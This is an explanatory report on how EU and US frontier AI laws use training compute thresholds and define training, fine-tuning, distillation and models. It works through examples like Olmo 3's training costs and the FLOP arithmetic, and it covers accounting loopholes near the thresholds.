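# Legal Definitions of AI Training, Modification and Models, and How They Fit Machine Learning Practice

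## How AI models are built, and why laws need to define the steps

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union regulates such models in its AI Act, and several proposals are before the US Congress. All these texts have to separate a few models from the rest, and most of them do it by the amount of computation used in training. Their definitions therefore rely on words such as "trained", "fine-tuning", "modified" and "model". Engineers use these words loosely because little in their work depends on exactly what each word covers, but in a statute that determines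 who has to comply.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The procedure takes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, or the answers produced from them.

### From raw text to a released model

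The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish how they built a model from beginning to end. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage for a model with 32 billion weights. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Frontier models cost far more, but their developers go through much the same steps.

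Pre-training comes first. The weights start as random numbers. The training program predicts each next token in a stretch of text, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across the whole dataset. The Olmo team used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Training took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, for a total of about 977,000 chip-hours, which cost a little under $2 million.

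The same procedure can then continue with different text. The Olmo team trained the model on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The two stages took about two and a half days, including evaluation. When a developer does this to a finished model, often somebody else's, it is usually called continued pre-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the main phase of one such run, which used 974 billion tokens to train a model specialised in Indian languages, took about 25,147 chip-hours on the newer H200 chip.

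For the first of its two extra stages, the Olmo team trained two copies of the model side by side, then merged them by arithmetically combining their weights into one set. Merging needs no training data and hardly any computation, unlike training the models beforehand and testing the result.

Fine-tuning uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, in this case worked examples of the reasoning and answers the team wanted. It still adjusts all 32 billion weights. The team tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took roughly 37,000 chip-hours and cost about $74,000. They then trained the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. No technical event marks the change from pre-training to fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the two use the same basic operations and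 differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

A cheaper kind of fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, called an adapter, which has no effect until someone loads it with the base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes training an adapter for a 32-billion-weight model on a single H100 chip. The model fitted because the frozen weights were stored in memory at reduced precision. The guide's planning figure for a small task is about 28 hours, which would cost about $56 at the Olmo team's price.

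In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The Olmo team's first run lasted about five days. After releasing the model, the team extended its best run by 21 days on 224 chips, about 113,000 chip-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, relative to the other steps, varies widely. The Indian-language model's final reinforcement learning run took 763 chip-hours, compared with about 17,205 for fine-tuning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 1,697 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and only 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training together. Most of the reinforcement learning time went on generating attempts, which took up 87% of a typical training step in the main stage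 for the larger of its two models.

Developers usually want smaller and cheaper versions as well. In distillation, they train a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Only the student's weights change, but the teacher has to run too. *What Broke & Why* budgets four H100s for training a 14-billion-weight student from a 32-billion-weight teacher running at reduced precision, and eight if the teacher runs at the usual precision. Distillation and fine-tuning can overlap. The Olmo fine-tuning data included synthetic reasoning, and where another model wrote those examples, training on them was both fine-tuning and distillation.

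Compression is usually the last step. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning deletes weights that have little effect. Quantizing the Indian-language model took 8 chip-hours, while the earlier steps took more than 53,000 in total.

### Counting the arithmetic

Laws measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a unit that, unlike chip-hours, does not depend on the chip. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The standard estimate of the FLOPs in a training run comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

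Take one token and one weight. To make a prediction, the program multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. A model with P weights therefore needs about 2P operations per token for this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works out how much each weight contributed to the error. It has two calculations to do per weight here, one to carry the error back to the layer before and one to find the correction to the weight itself, so the backward pass costs about twice as much, 4P. That makes 6P per token, and for D training tokens:

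C = 6 × P × D

For a model with 70 billion weights (P) trained on 15 trillion tokens (D), 6 × P × D is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 used in the American state laws. A model of the same size would reach 10^25 with about 24 trillion tokens and 10^26 with about 238 trillion. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pre-training, comes to about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

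The formula is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights in the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains this difference, which matters mainly for small models. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the operations that relate each token to the text before it, which grow with the length of the input. By their own formula, these operations add n/(12w) times the computation they counted, where n is the input length in tokens and w is the width of the model's internal layers. With a width of 5,000, that is 14% at 8,192 tokens, the length the Olmo team used for most of its training. At 65,000 tokens it is over 100%, unless the designers limit how much earlier text enters each calculation, as the Olmo team did in three of every four layers. In a "mixture-of-experts" model,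 which uses only some of its weights for any one token, P must count only the weights in use.

Chip records provide an imperfect cross-check on FLOP estimates. At the Olmo team's reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, processing 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The team used a quarter more because of crashes and other engineering problems. Anyone who calculated the FLOP from chip-hours, assuming the chips ran at full speed throughout, would overestimate it by a quarter.

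### Why computation became the legal measure

The case for putting this number into law rests on scaling laws, which relate what goes into a training run to how well the model performs. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss, the error in predicting the next token. The loss fell smoothly, in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is the computation used in training, when that computation was split well between model size and data. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

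Computation appeals to legislators largely because it can be estimated before training. A developer chooses P and D before the run begins and can estimate C with simple arithmetic, months before there is a model to test. Tests for dangerous abilities need a trained model, and by then somebody may have stolen or published the weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites further advantages from earlier work: computation correlates with capability and risk, is quantifiable, and can be verified by outsiders.

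Loss does not directly measure whether a model can do something dangerous. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring ability by fitting a similar curve to the share of benchmark problems a model solves. But that curve assumes the best possible split between model size and data, so a developer who splits the same budget badly gets a worse model for the same FLOP. Better data and methods also move the curve. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think with Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose developers used roughly six times as many tokens and so, by the formula, about six times the pre-training computation. Despite the difference in computation, the Olmo model scores higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest (78.1 against 70.9), though it scores lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level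 science (57.5 against 67.3).

Scaling laws therefore support using computation as a rough filter, but they offer little guidance on where to set the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds in force. The Biden administration introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it.

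### What a statute has to pin down

A court cannot enforce a duty to test a model before release unless it knows what counts as the model, what counts as its release, and who had to do the testing. A statute therefore needs to identify all three, but the way developers work makes this harder than it sounds.

Laws need to define what counts as one model. The Allen Institute released four models with 32 billion weights each from one pre-training run (a base model, Olmo 3 Think, Olmo 3.1 Think and Olmo 3.1 Instruct), along with the intermediate versions. A regulator could treat these as one model or as many. Casper and colleagues note that two models from the same base will often, though not always, behave alike, and that testing each separately may be wasteful. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead. They also distinguish a model from a system,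 which is one or more models plus the surrounding software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the model GPT-4o.

The event of training is also hard to define. Applying a threshold on training requires knowing when training starts and stops. The Olmo team ran an extra 21 days of reinforcement learning after release, which could equally be described as the end of the first model's training or as a modification that produced a second model. The choice has no legal effect for Olmo, which is far below every threshold, but it could determine whether a model just under a threshold crosses it.

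The AI Act assigns its duties to the provider, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. California's SB 53 assigns its duties to the frontier developer, a person who trains a frontier model using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations. Both definitions fit a company that does everything itself. Casper and colleagues would let a single "developer" include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners could not stay under a threshold by dividing the work.

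A legal definition can be under-inclusive, missing models its drafters had in mind, or over-inclusive, catching models they did not. The standard example of under-inclusion is a distilled model that has much of its teacher's ability but took a fraction of the training computation. The Center for Data Innovation adds quantization and pruning as other methods that take little computation. An over-inclusive definition might catch an ordinary model that took a great deal of computation to train, and the Center calls the result a compliance tax. Moving the computation threshold reduces one error but increases the other, since a lower threshold covers more distilled models but also more harmless ones.

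Some legal texts do not make clear which steps count as training. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos could not tell whether the total included computation spent on fine-tuning. Under such a rule, a cautious company may comply while a bolder one with an identical model does not.

A law may also cover a model without making anyone responsible for it. Suppose company A pre-trains the 70-billion-weight model from the calculation above, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and continues pre-training on 10 trillion more tokens, which adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. If the law counts only each company's own compute, neither is responsible for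 the model. If it counts the total, it must still specify whether responsibility falls on A, which used most of the compute but may never have heard of B, or on B, which used less but brought the total over the threshold.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

- California SB 1047: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
- US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023): President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
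- US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the export rule on model weights (January 2025): the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025.
- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024, with Commission enforcement for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).
- California SB 53: in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
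- New York RAISE Act: enacted, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.
- Illinois SB 315: Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and it starts in 2027.
- Great American AI Act (US House): a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered; not law.
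- FRONTIER Act (US House): a revised bill, not law as of 4 December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- MONITOR Act (US Senate): a bill, not law as of 4 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.
- SAFE AI Act (US House): a discussion draft, not law as of 4 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

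## The case for counting all training computation

Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust the same weights with the same kind of arithmetic, so a legislature can add up their computation instead of defining the differences between them. On this view, a law should count every operation that helped to make a model, whatever the developer calls the step, and compare the total with one threshold. The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws have all adopted some version of this rule.

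### One number, known before training

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that training compute tracks capability, that developers can calculate it easily before training, and that cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms. At their assumed price of $1.80 per H100 chip-hour, a main training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

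Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on benchmark scores can make the model do badly on that benchmark with little effect on its other abilities. But using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better algorithms do get more out of each operation, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress rather than evasion.

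They want the threshold to work only as a first filter, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify a regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine what precautions the developer must take. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. A large number of users does not show that a platform is harmful, but it is easy to check and helps the regulator decide where to look.

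The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give similar reasons for using compute to set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. Compute combines the number of weights and the amount of data into one figure, so only one threshold is needed, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. For the 10^25 threshold, it relies on recital 112 of the AI Act, which says that developers allocate computing resources well before a large run and so know in advance whether they will cross the threshold.

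None of this yet shows that a law should count *all* the training. Heim and Koessler themselves would count only pre-training, and they reject the EU's cumulative approach for three reasons:

- Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold on the sum.
- Fine-tuning is small. It usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%.
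- Developers fine-tune the same model again and again, and many of them are not the original developer. Recounting every time would be a heavy burden.

They accept that later training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. They would detect that improvement by testing the finished model.

The point about size is the weakest of the three. Counting fine-tuning does little harm if it adds only 1%, and in some recent models it adds much more. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took about 12% as many chip-hours as the model's initial pre-training. For the Indian-language model, fine-tuning took 68% as many chip-hours as the main phase of continued pre-training. These figures compare chip-hours rather than FLOP, but additions of that size could move a model across a threshold.

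A rule that counts only pre-training also needs a boundary between pre-training and later training, which engineers do not have. A developer near the threshold could call a large late stage "fine-tuning" and leave it out. The best argument for the cumulative rule is that it counts all techniques the same way, so the label makes no difference.

The missing empirical basis is a more serious problem. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, warns that a raw sum of pre-training and later training could become a steadily worse proxy for capability. If an operation used in later training improves a model more than one used in pre-training, a developer could stay far below the threshold and still build a model well beyond what the threshold was meant to catch. But this objection applies even more strongly to Heim and Koessler's own rule, because a pre-training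 count gives fine-tuning no weight at all. The sum gives an operation of fine-tuning the same weight as one of pre-training, which may be too little. A weighted sum would track capability better, but somebody would have to set the weights. Estimates of the benefit range from 5 to 20 times, so developers and regulators could argue over the weights, and the total would no longer be hard to dispute.

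### What the European text counts

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class with systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The article does not define "cumulative", but under Recital 111 the total covers everything a developer does "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding.

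The annex to the guidelines states this as a general rule. Providers should count all the computation that has gone, or will go, into making the model capable, and above all any that directly changes the weights. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

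For the lower threshold of 10^23, the same annex counts only the compute that directly changes the weights. One model can therefore have two different figures for "training compute" under the annex, depending on the threshold.

The recital and the guidelines also differ on when counting stops. The recital refers to work "prior to deployment". The Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it tells providers whose first estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring their compute throughout that lifecycle. A fine-tuning run the week after release would not count under the recital's wording, but the Commission evidently expects it to be counted.

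The threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can rebut by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not match the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence and cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. This arrangement is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and it makes overcounting and undercounting less serious.

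### What the American texts count

Under section 22757.11(i) of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

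Much of California's wording differs from the EU's. California counts integer operations as well as floating-point operations, while Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations. California's count does not stop at deployment, and its definition does not mention synthetic data. California also has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its capabilities are mediocre.

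"Material" is not defined. The phrase could mean that all fine-tuning counts and only the unnamed kinds of modification have to be material, or that fine-tuning has to be material too. This ambiguity is fairly harmless when adding up computation, since a trivial fine-tuning run adds a trivial number of operations. A bigger problem is that some very important changes, such as merging two models, add almost nothing to the total.

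California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are three of the merits that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, so any rival definition will be judged on criteria where compute is strongest. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself through a delegated act.

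New York now uses the same definition. Its original RAISE Act had a $100 million cost test and a separate provision for distilled models. The March 2026 amendment removed both and took California's wording almost verbatim, according to a law firm briefing, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same list of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. One difference is that New York gives its regulator direct power to make rules, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, so the regulator may be able to clarify how to count computation without a new statute.

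The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that passed its first chamber, repeats the sentence on computing power, though it defines "frontier developer" a little differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the enacted version also counts the original run plus material modifications. The three states therefore share one definition, which sets no method of calculation or margin of error.

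The second paragraph of California's definition settles a question that Executive Order 14110 left open. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, defines "floating-point operation" and "integer operation" but does not state whether fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The order covered the model if the threshold applied to the total, 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it applied only to the main run. The order's definition of an operation was also loose. It included any "assignment" of a floating-point number, which could literally mean storing a value in memory, whereas the usual formula, 6 × P × D, counts only multiplications and additions.

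### A model that crosses the line at the last step

Pre-training the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this example, the same company then trains it on 8 trillion more tokens and fine-tunes it on another 1 trillion, which is a lot for fine-tuning but keeps the arithmetic simple. Each stage uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

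| Step | Tokens | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Continued pre-training | 8 trillion | 3.36 × 10^24 | 9.66 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.008 × 10^25 |

The model crosses the EU threshold only during fine-tuning, the smallest step, and is still about a tenth of the way to the American one. Heim and Koessler would count the "large training run", which would keep the model below 10^25. Its official total would then depend on how the second step is classified. It would be 6.3 × 10^24 if that step is a separate enhancement and 9.66 × 10^24 if it is more pre-training. The cumulative rule avoids this question because it counts the second step either way.

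The example also shows that developers know the number in advance only if they have planned every step. A company that had planned only the first step would estimate 6.3 × 10^24 before starting and would not have to notify the Commission. Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify from the time it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. If the company decided on the other two steps a year later, the two weeks would start then, not when the fine-tuning run finished.

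Next comes the margin of error. The European Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If T is the true total and E the estimate, then T has to lie between 0.7 × E and 1.3 × E. Turning this round, E can be as low as T/1.3 and as high as T/0.7. For the model in the table:

- lowest permitted estimate: 1.008 × 10^25 / 1.3 = 7.8 × 10^24
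- highest permitted estimate: 1.008 × 10^25 / 0.7 = 1.44 × 10^25

An estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 is within the margin and well below the threshold. A model with a true total of up to 1.3 × 10^25 could have an acceptable estimate that does not exceed 10^25. For a model of this size, that total corresponds to about 31 trillion training tokens, compared with about 24 trillion at the threshold. The error can also go the other way, so a model with a true total only slightly above 7 × 10^24 could have an acceptable estimate above the threshold.

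This does not allow a company to work out 1.008 × 10^25 and then report 7.8 × 10^24. The company has to give its best estimate and document its method and assumptions. But the fine-tuning run that took the model over the threshold is only 4.2% of the total, about a seventh of the permitted error. Rounding could also hide the excess, because providers report their figure to two significant digits and 1.008 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is not greater than the threshold.

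For a model this close to the threshold, the law attaches consequences to a difference that no one is required to measure. The problem disappears for models further from the threshold. If a model's true total is 5 × 10^25, the lowest permitted estimate is 3.8 × 10^25, and the provider has to notify either way. Compute is therefore hard to dispute for most models, but not for those near a threshold, whose developers have the most reason to dispute it.

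### Which operations belong in the total

A rule that counts "all" training computation has to leave some things out. Before the run that produces a named model, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas and train models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If a law counted all of that, a company that experimented more would have a higher total than a rival with an identical model.

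The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, proposes accounting principles that resemble the EU annex in many places. Casper and colleagues, whose own principles are meant to prevent gaming, think several of the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from the regulator.

The Forum's and the EU's rules both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers can train with numbers stored in 16 bits or in 8, and chips process the shorter numbers faster. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Equal counting also prevents a developer from reducing its legal total by using shorter numbers. But it makes outside checks harder, because the same chip-hours can represent very different totals, so an inspector has to know which precision the developer used.

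Both also let the developer choose how to calculate. One method is 6 × P × D or a more detailed version of it. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed achieved. The result depends heavily on U. In one example, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. With those values, the 977,000 chip-hours of Olmo 3's initial pre-training come to 1.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula from weights and tokens gives 1.06 × 10^24. The two estimates agree only if utilisation was about 30%. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider must assume a value and could easily miss by more than the permitted 30%. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's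 Joint Research Centre, covers both methods and discusses the need for a standard method.

The sources disagree more clearly about recomputation. During the backward pass, the program needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per weight per token to the usual 6, or a third more. For the model in the table, this would add 3.36 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as the fine-tuning. The Forum and the EU annex exclude recomputation because it only saves memory. Casper and colleagues list this exclusion as a loophole. The Forum has the better argument, since the repeated work does not make the model more capable. But an inspector working from chip records would see the larger number and need the developer's help to work out the smaller one.

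The Forum also leaves out discarded branches, meaning versions of a model that the developer trained and then dropped. The EU annex reaches a similar result by excluding research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", along with testing that does not improve it. This boundary is hard to apply. The Olmo team tried four fine-tuning settings in parallel. If a developer does this and keeps only the best result, the other three runs affect the final weights only by showing which run to keep, which looks like a lesson learnt by humans. But when a developer generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the annex counts all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. By the same reasoning, the three discarded runs would count too.

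Some of the Forum's principles go further than the annex. It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It means this for small components of the calculation, not whole stages of training, but an error of that size would put the model in the table back below the threshold. It would also add up the computation of separate models only if they were trained together, at least in part. A product that switches between two separately trained models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would then contain no model above 10^26. Casper and colleagues object to this as well. They accept reasonable estimates but want developers to submit itemised accounts, so that a regulator can see what each stage contributed. The EU requires only the total and a description of how the provider estimated it.

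Casper and colleagues sometimes favour the smaller count. They would exclude the compute used to produce existing open resources, whereas the annex includes earlier training when a provider builds on existing weights, subject to separate rules for downstream modifiers. If the company in the table had downloaded its 70-billion-weight base model instead of training it, their principle would exclude the first 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and leave a total of 3.78 × 10^24, little more than a third of the EU threshold, even though the finished weights would be the same.

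## The case for naming fine-tuned and distilled models in the statute

A model's total training computation does not show how much of its ability came from another model. A company can fine-tune weights that somebody else trained, or distill a stronger model by training a new one on its answers. Either way, the company gets abilities that took far more computation to produce than it used. On this view, the law should name these techniques and cover the resulting models even when their own training computation is low.

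Pistillo and Villalobos make this argument about distillation and two related techniques. In kickstarting, a trained model demonstrates a task to a student, which may outperform its teacher. Reincarnation is a form of reinforcement learning that reuses earlier models to train a new one faster. They estimate that such techniques can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. A company could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold.

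They propose two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten for models made in these ways. New York's legislature passed something close to the first remedy in 2025. A year earlier, California's legislature had tried to address inherited ability in a bill that focused on fine-tuning.

### Covered models and derivatives in SB 1047

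The final text of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as either of the following:

- a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

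Developers would have estimated the costs from average cloud prices at the start of the training run. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost minimum in the first definition. Under the second definition, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, well over the $10 million minimum, so whether a model qualified would have depended on the operation count.

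The bill also created a class of "covered model derivatives", with four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, such as access to new tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Anyone who did enough fine-tuning to meet the second definition became the developer of a new covered model.

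Fine-tuning meant "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". This included continued pre-training and most reinforcement learning, so a developer could not have avoided the definition by calling a large run something else. But it applied only to models that the bill already covered. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.5 × 10^26, but the second definition does not apply because the base was never a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the fine-tuning would not have counted. A court might have counted it as "training" under the first definition, but the separate rule for fine-tuning makes that reading harder to defend. SB 53 removes the problem by adding together the operations used in both stages.

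Distilled models would probably not have been covered either. Pistillo and Villalobos think the wording on other modifications and combined software could have included them. But every kind of derivative starts with a copy of a covered model, and a distilled model with its own weights is not a copy of the model it was trained to imitate.

### How the California drafts changed

Lawmakers had begun with a broader test. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft also covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This test could have covered a strong student model, but it required a judgement about performance, and the final bill used fixed numbers instead.

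*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version with the 3 × 10^25 threshold but no $10 million minimum. That version listed three kinds of derivative, and its definition of fine-tuning applied to any "trained model". By the end of August, lawmakers had added the minimum and a fourth kind of derivative, for combined software, and had limited the definition of fine-tuning to covered models and their derivatives.

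The $10 million minimum seems to have opened a new gap. Under the June version, a copy fine-tuned with any amount of computing up to 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. Under the final version, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 fit none of the four kinds of derivative unless somebody had also combined it with other software. It was no longer unmodified, its fine-tuning had cost too little for the third kind, and its modification was not "unrelated to fine-tuning". Spending the same $50,000 on an adapter would have left the original weights unchanged, so that copy arguably still counted as a derivative. The choice between the two methods has little to do with how dangerous the result is.

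The committee, by contrast, worried that the threshold of 3 × 10^25 was too high. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the training total. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety while others added nearly a third of its original computation. The comparison shows that a threshold based on computation can be far from the point at which a model starts to act differently, though it exaggerates the problem, because a change in behaviour may be only a change of tone or format. The committee responded by letting the state agency revise the threshold as evidence came in.

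### New York's distillation clause

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025. Five weeks earlier, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had said that OpenAI had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation from OpenAI's model to train a competing one (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). The version of the bill that both chambers passed in June, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

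The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger AI model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that include the desired answer.

Gluck describes the clause as extending coverage to smaller models derived from large ones. Spoken Goods' *Meet the politician the AI industry is trying to stop*, a summary of an interview with Bores, links it to China's use of distillation to get around US export controls on chips. The clause was poorly suited to that second purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought in June 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, the clause would not have covered a Chinese model distilled from any other American model at the time.

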